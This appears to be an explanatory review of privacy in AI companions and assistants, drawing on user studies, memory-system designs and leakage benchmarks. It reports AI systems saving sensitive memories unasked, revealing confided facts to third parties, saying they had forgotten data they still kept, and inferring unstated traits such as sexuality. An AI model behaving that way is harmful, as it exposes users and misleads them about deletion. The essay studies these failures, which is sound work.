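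Some users described difficulty leaving. One said the bot still sent notifications most days after they had deleted the chat history, turned off messages and archived the conversation. Another said they were "very addicted" but would leave if the platform demanded an identity document.

The keyword search selected people who were already discussing privacy, which limits what these posts can establish. Azam and colleagues also don't report how common each concern was or how many posts remained after they removed irrelevant ones. The complaints also don't prove what a platform did. The chatbot that guessed Germany might have used the user's internet address or been lucky. The posts are much better evidence of the standards people apply, because a user can be wrong about what a company did and still reveal what they would find unacceptable.

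In the posts, users' expectation of anonymity also conflicts with their expectation that children will be kept out. Some participants in the study by Ma and colleagues favoured stricter age checks or special versions for minors, but they recognised that this would require everybody to reveal their real identity, which many didn't want to do.

Users were more positive about memory, though they had reservations. Seven of the 12 participants Taheri and colleagues interviewed liked an assistant to remember information about their disability or body between conversations, because they didn't have to explain everything again. But after one participant mentioned caregivers who prepare things in the morning, the assistant ended every suggestion to drink water in the evening with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even though no caregiver was there. Another participant did research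 for clients, and an assistant recorded the clients' employers as the participant's own.

Two participants judged such reminders by their relevance to the current conversation. One of them also wanted the assistant to say where a remembered fact came from and why it was bringing it up, which Taheri and colleagues call provenance. By the relevance test, a companion could reasonably mention the married man's confession when he asks how to talk to his wife, but not when he asks how to fix the dishwasher. Such a rule is hard to set in advance. When the interviewer proposed letting users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it, four of the eight people who discussed the idea declined it. One explained that nobody can say beforehand when a fact will become relevant.

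Participants in a study by Ma and colleagues accepted a companion recalling what they had chosen to tell it, but found it invasive for a companion to research them or make inferences about them unasked. One man with a Nomi partner said it would be "a little creepy" if a chatbot looked him up without being asked and announced where he lived.

### A survey experiment on passing chats to others

Tran and colleagues tested norms about disclosure with factorial vignettes, which are short scenarios whose details researchers vary at random. Each vignette told participants that someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. Seven details, or factors, varied:

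- the recipient (seven options, including a hospital, an insurance company and a big technology company)
- its location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose (eight options, from fighting terrorism to personalising advertising)
- the conversations involved (all of them, or only those on a subject such as health, work or personal relationships)
- whether the participant was asked for consent, informed about the collection or not informed
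- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying details were removed

These options can produce 10,080 vignettes. Each participant rated 30 of them from 0 to 100 on how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings of each kind. Because the details vary independently, researchers can compare all the vignettes that mention a hospital with all those that mention an insurer, and the other details should roughly balance out.

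The ratings aren't independent of each other, since one person may give low scores to everything while another is generous. The researchers therefore used a linear mixed model, a statistical method that gives each person a separate starting point. In simplified form:

*rating = score for a reference scenario + adjustments for changed details + the person's own tendency to rate high or low + unexplained variation*

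In the reference scenario, a US hospital receives all of someone's conversations to improve the experience of using AI. It asks for consent in advance, and the conversations are anonymised and stripped of identifying details. In the model, this scenario scores 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. The table shows how some changes to the scenario affect those scores.

| Change from the reference scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
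|---|---|---|
| The person isn't informed | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| The person is informed but not asked | −0.37* | +0.23* |
| The conversations aren't anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12* |
| Identifying details are left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| A big technology company replaces the hospital | +1.28* | +0.18* |
| The purpose is personalised advertising | −0.71* | +0.08* |
| Only chats about social life and relationships are shared | −1.50* | +1.31* |

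*\*The model could not reliably distinguish this difference from zero.*

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care mainly about procedural safeguards, and that recipient, purpose, content and location have no detectable effect. But the safeguards had small effects too, the largest being 4.15 points, or about an eighth of the ratings' standard deviation. In one scenario, a US insurance company receives someone's conversations about relationships for use in advertising, without informing the person, anonymising the chats or removing identifying details. Adding up the adjustments gives this scenario an appropriateness score of about 32, compared with 41 for the reference scenario. Both scores are below the midpoint of 50, so the safeguards make sharing less objectionable but still not acceptable to the average participant.

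Informing people did about as well as asking for their consent, so the experiment shows that people dislike not being told, but not that they value a choice more than a notice. The vignette's wording may explain the similar results, because it said only that people had been asked for consent, not whether they had agreed. Someone who imagined refusing might have thought that the company shared the chats anyway.

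### Why did the recipient make no difference?

A hospital and a technology company received nearly the same ratings, which is strange because both contextual integrity and the earlier survey experiments that Nissenbaum cites suggest that the recipient matters.

Tran and colleagues probably had enough data to detect a large average preference for hospitals over technology companies. Their published standard errors imply that the average appropriateness score for a technology company is probably between 0.8 points below and 3.4 points above the score for a hospital. The location result is less certain because the published appropriateness figures for China and the European Union duplicate those of two recipients, evidently by mistake. The corresponding figures for concern show no detectable effect of location.

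But the hospital's average may hide large differences, because contextual integrity predicts that people will judge the combination of details, and differences that depend on the combination can cancel out in an average. It is familiar for a hospital to receive conversations about health in order to assess someone's mental health. But the experiment paired every recipient with every purpose, so much of the hospital's average came from unusual combinations, such as a hospital receiving conversations about someone's job in order to personalise advertising. The main models had a single adjustment for each detail and none for pairs such as hospital and health. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives. They have published their data, so others can look for such patterns.

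The format may also have drawn attention away from the recipient. The vignettes always listed the details in the same order, with the recipient, location and purpose in the first sentence and the three safeguards at the end. Participants made 60 judgements as part of a survey that took a median of 17.5 minutes. In a pilot, the researchers required at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it lengthened the survey and participants disliked it. They discarded responses completed in under nine minutes, but tired readers may still have skimmed to the last few sentences, where the difference between "removed" and "not removed" is easy to spot.

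Other answers from the same participants suggest that they do distinguish between types of data and purposes. Their average willingness to give chatbots data in exchange for more personalised responses was 63 out of 100 for chatbot history, 35 for search history and 17 for email. Their average willingness to let other services use their chat history was 47 for improving product recommendations and 27 for making their social media posts more popular. These gaps are far larger than any in the vignettes. The questions measured willingness instead of appropriateness, named a benefit for the user, and were not part of the original preregistered plan. Even so, it seems unlikely that people are indifferent to where their data goes and why.

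The score of 63 for chat history is especially relevant to companions. On average, people were willing to let chatbots use their past conversations to personalise replies, but they rated passing those conversations to an outside organisation as inappropriate. This fits what users told the interviewers about memory.

A second explanation is that users have a low opinion of any sharing. Across all the vignettes, appropriateness averaged 37.6 and concern 67.3. These averages don't rule out differences between recipients, since ratings could have fallen further for the worst ones. But they would make sense if people thought that none of the seven organisations should read their chats. Hospitals, charities and insurers all have no part in a conversation with ChatGPT. Someone who keeps a diary might object about equally to a hospital and a bank reading it, and still have norms about who may read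 it.

Tran and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that users really do judge new technologies by familiar principles such as consent, regardless of who receives the data. The interviews partly support this. Five participants in the study by Taheri and colleagues were more willing to accept a company's further use of their data if nobody could link it to them, but they also wanted that use to serve a shared purpose, such as science or better AI for disabled people. Also, not all three safeguards are clearly transmission principles, because removing someone's name changes the information shared as well as the condition for sharing it.

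The results probably mean that users have a general norm against giving their chats to outsiders, and that the design hid most of the distinctions they make among outsiders. The experiment also included no vignettes in which a conversation went to a spouse, parent or colleague, the recipients who worried people most in the interviews. It therefore can't show that the married man would be as content for his wife to read his message as for a researcher to read it.

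### What disabled users said about sharing images

A survey by the American Foundation for the Blind found a large effect from a simpler comparison. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 458 were disabled, including 290 who were blind or had low vision. All 622 came from a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults, for which the foundation recruited disabled participants who used AI at least occasionally.

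The survey asked disabled and nondisabled people whether they would prefer AI or a human to read sensitive material to them. In both groups, 60% preferred AI if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, 17% of disabled people and 28% of nondisabled people preferred AI.

This challenges the idea that disabled people will readily give up privacy for access. It also fits the distinction that Taheri and colleagues draw between the assistant and the company. A human reader might gossip. A tool that keeps nothing avoids that problem, but much of this advantage disappears once a company gets the images.

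The result is compatible with the vignette experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Hanuschock and Silverman compared having no outside recipient with having one, whereas every vignette had one. Together, the studies suggest that users care a great deal about whether their information leaves the conversation, but it remains unclear which organisations they would prefer to receive it. Because the private version combined a promise not to save with a promise not to share, the survey can't show which condition caused the drop. Participants were also considering images of sensitive material, such as bank statements, and might feel differently about a chat that had no human alternative.

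### Why people disclose despite their concerns

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves even though they care about privacy. On average, participants in the study by Tran and colleagues leaned towards disbelieving that their chats would stay private, scoring 40 out of 100. Yet 27% had used ChatGPT for mental health support, 21% had discussed personal relationships and 6% had discussed sexual or erotic topics. These figures may be low. The researchers note that their participants reported much less sexual role play than other studies have found in chatbot data, though those studies covered different users.

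Researchers call this kind of mismatch between concern and conduct the privacy paradox. A cynic would say that people's conduct shows what they really want, because they keep chatting despite their stated concerns. On this view, surveys exaggerate how much privacy matters to people, and customers have already accepted that the company keeps their intimate chats.

Chiu and Foote reject the charge of inconsistency. Their participants disclosed feelings but held back identifying details, which they considered more dangerous to share. Four of the 15 used false names, and one used a separate email address. Several refused to share photos or full names. Ma and colleagues found similar habits. Nine of their 17 participants protected their own or other people's identities, and seven kept their AI relationships separate from the rest of their lives. One woman masked other people's faces in photos.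 These precautions take effort, so the concern is harder to dismiss as mere talk.

The precautions may not work very well. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees thought that text couldn't really be traced to its author, whereas a participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues suspected that the AI could tell who was asking even without a name. The second view is safer, because an account can carry a payment record or a phone number, and the details in a long conversation can identify someone to people who know them. If the married man uses a false name but describes his wife's job and the date of their wedding, a friend who reads the chat will probably recognise them both.

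Other people disclose because they assume that companies already have everything and that holding back is pointless, an attitude Chiu and Foote describe as privacy cynicism. Some avoid thinking about the company because it would spoil the conversation. Others need the help. The woman who would choose her partner over privacy also said that the relationship had made her a better person. Her choice shows that she values the relationship more than the privacy she gives up, but she might still accept both if the company offered them.

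The cynic also confuses two information flows. A user who types a message accepts that the companion will receive it, and perhaps that the company will store it. That is little evidence that the user accepts it being passed to an advertiser. To test that from behaviour, researchers would have to observe what users do when they can refuse that sharing and still have the conversation.

Surveys have the opposite problem, because respondents don't have to live with their answers. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would trade access to their data for a chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. Most scores were low, with an average of 25 out of 100 for email, but nobody was offered the subscription. Similarly, the Reddit user who promised to leave over an identity check might have stayed. Users who said they had already deleted their accounts provide stronger evidence, although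 they are a self-selected group because they chose to post about it.

Stated preferences also cannot establish what people would want if they understood the system. One participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues learned only during the interview that assistants can remember things between conversations. The woman who sent her AI partner the photo by the sea told Ma and colleagues that she later came across a setting for keeping her chats out of model training. She felt she had been deceived all along and switched the training off.

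## What companions store and when they bring it up

A companion's memory consists mostly of text notes about the user, saved by software outside the language model. Confiding in a companion does not in itself change the model. The software adds some of the notes to later prompts, the text the model receives before it writes a reply. Privacy can therefore fail when the software saves a note or, much later, when the model uses one.

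### How a remark becomes a memory

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, divide the work of a memory system into retaining, recalling, consolidating and deleting information. In a typical design, the married man's confession goes through these steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and writes a short statement, such as "User is questioning his sexuality."
2. **Storage.** The platform saves the statement in a database, usually separately from the chat log. Some systems keep the user's exact words instead.
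3. **Retrieval.** When the man writes again, the software picks out memories for the new conversation. It may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text, and choose the memories closest to his new message.
4. **Insertion.** The software puts the chosen memories into the prompt along with the new message.
5. **Consolidation.** From time to time, the software merges duplicates and replaces outdated statements. The note might become "User came out to his wife in May."
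6. **Deletion.** The software erases the statement, or hides it from future searches.

Many assistants skip the selection in step 3. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, in which the software puts the full list of memories before the new message in a single prompt. The model then receives the man's confession along with his question about a dishwasher, and only the model's judgement can keep the confession out of the answer.

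### What the controls do

In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system for ChatGPT, according to the technology site Thurrott (2026). A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" draws on many conversations to write a summary of the user, without the user having to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. The older list of saved memories often went out of date or contradicted itself.

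The help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes several controls that sound alike but have different effects.

| Control | Effect | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The original chat, file or email |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
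| Delete a chat | The chat disappears from the user's history | Any saved memory made from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Start a temporary chat | The chat creates no memories | Existing memories, which ChatGPT may still use unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" |

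To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the memory of it and every chat, file or connected app that contains it. Telling the companion "Don't mention this again" improves horizontal privacy, because the companion drops the subject, but not vertical privacy, because the company keeps the record.

ChatGPT can also list the chats or memories behind a reply. One of the disabled users interviewed by Taheri and colleagues wanted provenance close to this. But both the list and the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may be incomplete, so users who find nothing about their health in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT remembers nothing about it.

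Companion software uses the same mechanisms but often records more. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of companion and assistant systems, found that assistants mostly keep what helps them continue a task, while companions more often keep a history of the relationship. Some also store their own conclusions about the user, which the user never confirmed. One companion, Miru, has instructions to record the user's emotional triggers and habits, and how the user responded when it made contact unprompted. Another, N.E.K.O, keeps only conversations the user took part in, and also records the user's corrections.

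These systems also differ in how they forget. In ChatGPT, forgetting means deletion, whereas a memory component called Ombre Brain makes memories fade gradually, as human memories do. Fading may make a companion more lifelike, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a confession deleted immediately. Some of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed removed conversations to shape what their companion "knew" about them, though one was sure that the provider kept a copy.

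The natural way for a companion user to delete something is to ask in the chat. Goel and colleagues tested such requests on five research memory systems. They gave each system a chain of related facts over several sessions, then asked it to forget one fact and change another. A deletion counted as successful only if the chatbot knew the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterwards. Their own prototype, MilaMem, carried out 47% of deletions, the open-source system Letta carried out 19%, and the other three carried out none. Every system completed less than 4% of the changes, which also required the chatbot to answer correctly about facts that depended on the changed one.

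Some of these failures come from the test set-up. For example, one system that scored zero can delete records by their identification number, but the researchers didn't include that function when they connected to it. The results therefore don't measure how often deletion fails in ChatGPT or a commercial companion, but they do show that a chatbot's "I've forgotten it" is weak evidence of deletion. Even when MilaMem successfully deletes a memory, it only hides it from searches and keeps the original text in a log.

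Not storing the information at all may work better. Goel and colleagues put a filter in front of MilaMem that applied rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information." Without the filter, the system could recall everything it was supposed to discard. With the filter, it recalled at most 16% of those facts, but it also lost 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

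*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that ChatGPT had stored about real users. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their data and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memories about 65 of them, along with the messages that triggered each memory.

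| Finding | Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of memories followed no detected request | Search for words such as "remember" and "store" | Not reported |
| 28% contained personal data | GPT-4o, using the GDPR's definition | 74% on average for these two |
| 7% contained special-category data, such as health or religion | GPT-4o, using the GDPR's definition | 74% on average for these two |
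| 52% contained psychological information | GPT-4o, using seven kinds of mental state | 93% |

ChatGPT had also stored health information about 35% of participants. That is probably a percentage of the 65 people who had any memories, rather than of all 80 participants, because the study also reports that 91% had personal data stored, and 91% of 80 would be about 73 people.

Dash and colleagues compared these figures with OpenAI's stated policy. In January 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, which is consistent with the 96% figure. But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked. About 140 memories contained special-category data, and users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 had contained such data, roughly 60 memories would still have gone against the policy.

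This calculation depends on GPT-4o's labels, which differed from the human ones about a quarter of the time. The category makes up only 7%, so a modest number of false positives could account for much of it. The 96% figure is more reliable, although the search may have missed requests phrased in unexpected ways. The search words listed in the study are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

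The 52% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because "psychological information" included any desire or preference. Desires appeared in 73% of those memories, compared with 14% for emotions. A memory that someone wants to eat more cheaply would count. But other memories recorded the kind of thing people tell a companion, such as one user's loneliness despite having friends and family.

GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories restated or paraphrased the user's words and that 4% had no support, though some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one weakly supported case, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

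The main problem under contextual integrity is that automatic saving changes the transmission principle from temporary to persistent without asking the user. Many users may welcome this, but they can't judge a record if they don't know it exists.

The study predates the redesign of June 2026, so its percentages may not describe ChatGPT today. OpenAI's assurance about sensitive information was also missing from the help page in late October 2026. OpenAI instead warned users there that such information can appear in memory if they share it, and suggested reviewing their settings or using a temporary chat.

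Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a test on 36 messages, the two human reviewers thought around nine in ten rewritten messages still led to a useful answer. This could work well for factual questions, but it's a poor fit for companions, since people confide in them to talk about themselves.

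### Stored facts in the wrong task

Storing a fact causes further trouble if the model later reveals it to someone who shouldn't have it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models prevent this. It created ten fictional people with an average of 147 stored facts each, on topics such as health, money and relationships, then had models write messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank.

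Every fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The researchers had GPT-5 judge each pairing of fact and task from the viewpoints of someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept only the pairings on which all three viewpoints agreed. The average task had about seven facts to share and 84 to withhold.

Their main measure looks for the worst case:

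*Violation@n = the share of facts that the model reveals at least once, in n attempts at every task where it should withhold them*

A second measure, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. A model needs to do well on both, because one that reveals nothing would have no violations but would be useless.

| Model | Facts wrongly revealed at least once in five attempts | Necessary facts included |
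|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violations included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and telling a financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medication. Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld.

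GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. The measure counts a fact as soon as it leaks once, so the total grows with more tasks and attempts, and 25.1% is the share of facts that leaked at least once, not the share that leaked in any one message. The rise still matters because a user who asks for help every day also gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and a disclosure can't be undone once the recipient, such as a landlord, has read it.

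Some facts also seem to leak much more easily than others. If every fact had a 9.6% chance of leaking in each round of 40 tasks, about 40% would have leaked after five rounds. The actual total was 25%, so the same facts must have leaked repeatedly.

CIMemories has weaknesses. Its people are fictional, and an AI model decided what was appropriate, although restricting the test to unanimous judgements should have excluded most borderline cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make little sense in isolation, and that the published data lacks many labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The test covers messages to outsiders, whereas a companion mostly replies to its user, so it applies best to general assistants that people both confide in and use to write emails.

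### Do newer models and better training help?

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. Goel and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, using 729 writing tasks. The model revealed something inappropriate in 58% to 72% of tasks with the five memory systems, and in 3% without memory. These are percentages of tasks, not facts, so they don't show that newer models are worse. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may have hurt its performance, since in CIMemories a reasoning version of Qwen3 committed fewer violations than an ordinary version.

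Pulipaka and colleagues tested a situation closer to companionship, in which the model replies to the user but draws on an irrelevant part of the user's life. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18% and Gemini 3 Pro in 60%. They searched for cases that provoke failure and counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad, so everyday rates are probably much lower. But the range shows that a companion's discretion depends heavily on which model the platform chooses.

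Showing the model fewer memories can reduce leakage, but it also makes the model more likely to miss helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues inserted only memories that closely resembled the new message, average leakage fell from 50% to zero at the strictest setting, but failures to make proper use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Both changes were smaller when another language model selected the memories. Leakage fell to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

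Goel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a filter that passed on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them. Leaks fell from 58% to 32% of tasks, and helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%. The filter improved the system overall, because answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%.

Instructions alone are less effective. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but left out more necessary ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a similar loss of helpfulness when models reason explicitly about contextual integrity before answering.

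The same work then trains models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer. Including appropriate information raises the score and including anything inappropriate lowers it, so staying silent does not raise the score. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* reproduces a research abstract that describes this kind of training on just 700 invented examples. The training substantially reduced improper disclosure without harming performance, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human labels.

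Further training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that even training that looks harmless can make a model worse at handling contextual privacy, including on CIMemories. A platform that adapts a general model to play affectionate characters should therefore retest how the adapted model handles private information.

### Accurate recall at the wrong moment

A companion can also upset its user without telling anyone else anything. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One complained that a companion "cannot tell which memories fit which moment". Interviews with eight of the users produced eight themes:

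- **Care.** Remembering can feel caring, and ignoring what a user has already explained is frustrating.
- **Natural continuity.** One user liked a companion asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, which continued a shared activity without any announcement that it remembered.
- **Timing.** The same user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if she was okay, two days after she had been in a low mood.
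- **Closed topics.** Users disliked a companion returning to painful events they had tried to leave behind.
- **Control.** One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored.
- **Change.** Companions brought up colds and moods that had long passed.
- **Labels.** One user objected to being treated as introverted in every situation.
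- **Accuracy and proportion.** Companions invented events, confused one person with another or mentioned a single true detail far too often.

Guo and colleagues used these themes to write Reconsider, a set of instructions telling the model to run five checks on each memory. The table shows how the checks apply to the married man's confession when he later asks for a restaurant recommendation for his wedding anniversary.

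| Check | Question | Anniversary restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, and does it still hold? | It is his, but he wrote "I think", and much may have changed |
| Boundary and permission | Is this use allowed now? | He has not forbidden it, but confiding a secret is not permission to raise it at any time |
| Marginal value | Would the reply be worse without it? | No, since location, price and food matter more |
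| Present justification | Why bring it up now? | Nothing in his request calls for it |
| Scope | What does the memory support? | It shows that he has doubts about his sexuality, but not that he wants to leave his wife |

The model can then ignore each memory, let it shape the reply silently, mention it, or ask first. Here it should ignore the confession and suggest restaurants. If he asked how to tell his wife, it should mention the confession, because the question is about that. If he wrote that he had felt like a fraud at dinner, it could ask whether he wanted to talk about something from before, without naming the secret. If he asked for help with an anniversary card, it might use the confession silently by avoiding lines about passion. But if he had told it to leave the subject alone, Reconsider would rule out even silent use.

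To test the procedure, Guo and colleagues gave five models 80 invented scenarios, once with Reconsider and once with brief ordinary instructions. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of replies without labels showing which instructions produced each reply. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 37% of pairs and the ordinary version in 21%, a margin of 15 percentage points (calculated before rounding). Fable 5.1 preferred Reconsider by 23 points.

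In one scenario, a user had finished an exam, felt good about it and wanted to celebrate. The ordinary reply brought sleeplessness and worries about failing back up by suggesting the user put them aside. With Reconsider, the reply mentioned only "recent tension" and offered ideas for the evening. But Reconsider could also make a model hold back too much. When a user mentioned losing sleep over "that thing", the ordinary reply was to ask whether it was the delayed project or the lease renewal. With Reconsider, the model replied that it couldn't guess, and both judges preferred the ordinary reply.

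The margins are weak evidence that users would prefer Reconsider, because no users rated the replies. The judges often disagreed, and the pattern suggests favouritism. Where both had a preference, they reached opposite verdicts on 51% of the pairs written by GPT, compared with 28% for other models. When they scored the ordinary replies individually, each gave relatively high scores to models from its own company. The researchers also wrote the procedure and the scenarios from the same interviews, which probably helped Reconsider.

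Much of Reconsider's advantage may also come from the general conversation advice it includes. In a follow-up with two of the models, Guo and colleagues compared the full instructions with a version that left out the parts about memory. The margins shrank to 6 and 8 points, too small to establish that the memory checks themselves help. The checks are a useful record of what users care about, but not a proven remedy. They also cannot replace access control, because the model still receives every memory it is supposed to ignore.

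### When companions forget

Many users have the opposite complaint, that their companion forgets. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, searched a Reddit forum about Replika for reports of faults and related language from 2017 to the start of 2021. Of the 14,081 posts and comments they collected, 866 concerned lost progress, where the companion had failed to build on what it had learned. The word "forgot" appeared 417 times.

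Vidler and Middleweek argue that such failures reveal attachment, because when the relationship breaks down, people describe what they expected from it. Forgetting a user's job is a minor technical fault in an assistant, but in a companion it can suggest to the user that the companion was never listening. This fits what Ma and colleagues heard from people who saved screenshots of conversations with their AI partners.

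These figures can't show how common the problem is today, because they come from posts that matched a list of keywords and were written before Replika used modern language models. The average tone of the posts about lost progress was also slightly positive, so many of the people who wrote them may not have been very upset. But Guo and colleagues found the same frustration in 2026. One participant had to give the AI the same instructions and materials again.

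A companion that deleted everything after each chat would therefore satisfy a strict rule of data minimisation but disappoint many of its users.

### Which uses of memory fit users' norms?

Keeping what a user has said fits the norms of companionship if the user knows it is stored and can correct or delete it. How long to keep it depends on what it is. A companion should remember a partner's name indefinitely, but one of Guo and colleagues' participants thought a week was long enough for a passing mood. The software should get the user's clear consent before saving information about health, sexuality and similar matters, because users can't object to a record they have never seen.

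**Using a memory silently** is often the most welcome way to use it, as when a companion suggests restaurants that a wheelchair user can enter. It is also the hardest use to notice or challenge. It is appropriate when the memory helps with the user's current request and the user can find out afterwards that the companion used it, but not when the user has closed the subject.

**Mentioning a memory** needs a stronger reason, because it changes the conversation and anyone nearby may see the screen. A question about the same subject or a shared activity that the user would expect to continue is reason enough. Similarity alone is not enough, as the karaoke singer's experience shows. When in doubt, the companion should ask without revealing the secret.

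**Carrying a memory into another context** has the weakest support. One participant in Guo and colleagues' study started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it, and current models do not reliably keep such things separate. If the user has only changed the topic with the same companion, relevance can justify using the memory. When the companion writes to a landlord, an employer or a wife, the information also reaches a new recipient, so the companion should include a confided fact only if the task requires it and the user has agreed.

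## Inferring sexuality, mental health and other unstated traits

Suppose the married man never types his confession. Over a month, he tells his companion only the following, each time for an everyday reason.

| Session | What he writes | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Help me text my wife that I'll be late on Thursday." When the companion asks what is keeping him at work, he changes the subject. | He is married and busy |
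| 2 | "What do people wear to the Lantern? Would I run into colleagues there?" | He is going to a new bar |
| 3 | "Not sleeping. Can a marriage survive something that's nobody's fault?" | He has trouble at home |
| 4 | He pastes in the Lantern's calendar to ask about parking. It lists a Thursday support group for men who are coming out. | The bar hosts a support group |

Together, these remarks suggest that he attends the group and may be gay or bisexual, although he has said neither. A language model can guess this without special software because it has learned associations between what people write and their traits during training. The memory system puts remarks from different weeks into one prompt, so anyone who asks the model about the man's sexuality will get a guess that draws on all four sessions. Even if nobody asks, the associations can affect how the model words its replies.

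Weak clues can add up quickly because their effects multiply. If the clues are independent of each other:

*new odds = starting odds × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2 × ...*

The strength of a clue is how many times more common it is among people with the trait than among people without it. If the odds that a man is gay or bisexual start at 1 to 30, and three independent clues are each five times more common among such men, the odds become 125 to 30, a probability of about 80%. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't explicitly do this calculation. Real clues overlap. If the man is going to the group to support his brother, that one fact explains the Thursdays, the bar and the calendar, and treating them as independent makes the estimated probability far too high.

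Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 invented histories for *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, in which no single session reveals the sensitive fact. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code, and later finds a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. A filter that checks each memory as the software saves it would find nothing to remove.

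### From a possible guess to an action

A model's ability to guess a trait doesn't affect the user until something else happens, such as the system recording the guess or someone acting on it. Most research measures only what a model could infer, so high accuracy in a study doesn't show that any companion platform keeps a list of its gay or depressed users.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan before OpenAI redesigned the feature. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of them without a detectable request, almost the same share as Dash and colleagues found. Zaman and Hoque argue that the system turns passing complaints into lasting traits, for example by recording a question about a cough as a "persistent dry cough", which goes beyond what the user said.

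Their figures don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest health information. Their classifier rated about 3.6% of conversations and about 3.6% of memories as high risk. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or addiction, made up just under 2% of each.

The chatbot itself is often the first to act on an inference. Yang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the memories that six systems had made from their invented histories. They asked it for help with an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact, and told it not to volunteer private information. It still stated the whole fact, linking the right person to a service, place and date, in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the memory system. When given the full history instead, it did so in 23% of cases. The model completed at most a fifth of the tasks properly, so these rates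 may not hold for the stronger models that many platforms use.

A chatbot that voices a guess about a user can also end up storing it as fact. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, with traits taken from US census data, who each talked to an assistant in 80 sessions. When the assistant could consult its memory, 38% of its replies mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session. Users often confirmed it or didn't correct it, and the system recorded the result. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more about these users than about users whose assistant had no access to memory.

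It is hard for a user to stop a companion from inferring these traits. A woman whose companion asks about her husband can correct it by mentioning her wife, but then she has come out to it. Refusing to answer is also a clue. Simulated users with a disability declined to discuss disability 12 percentage points more often than those without one, and after a refusal the model's predictions moved towards the more sensitive answer.

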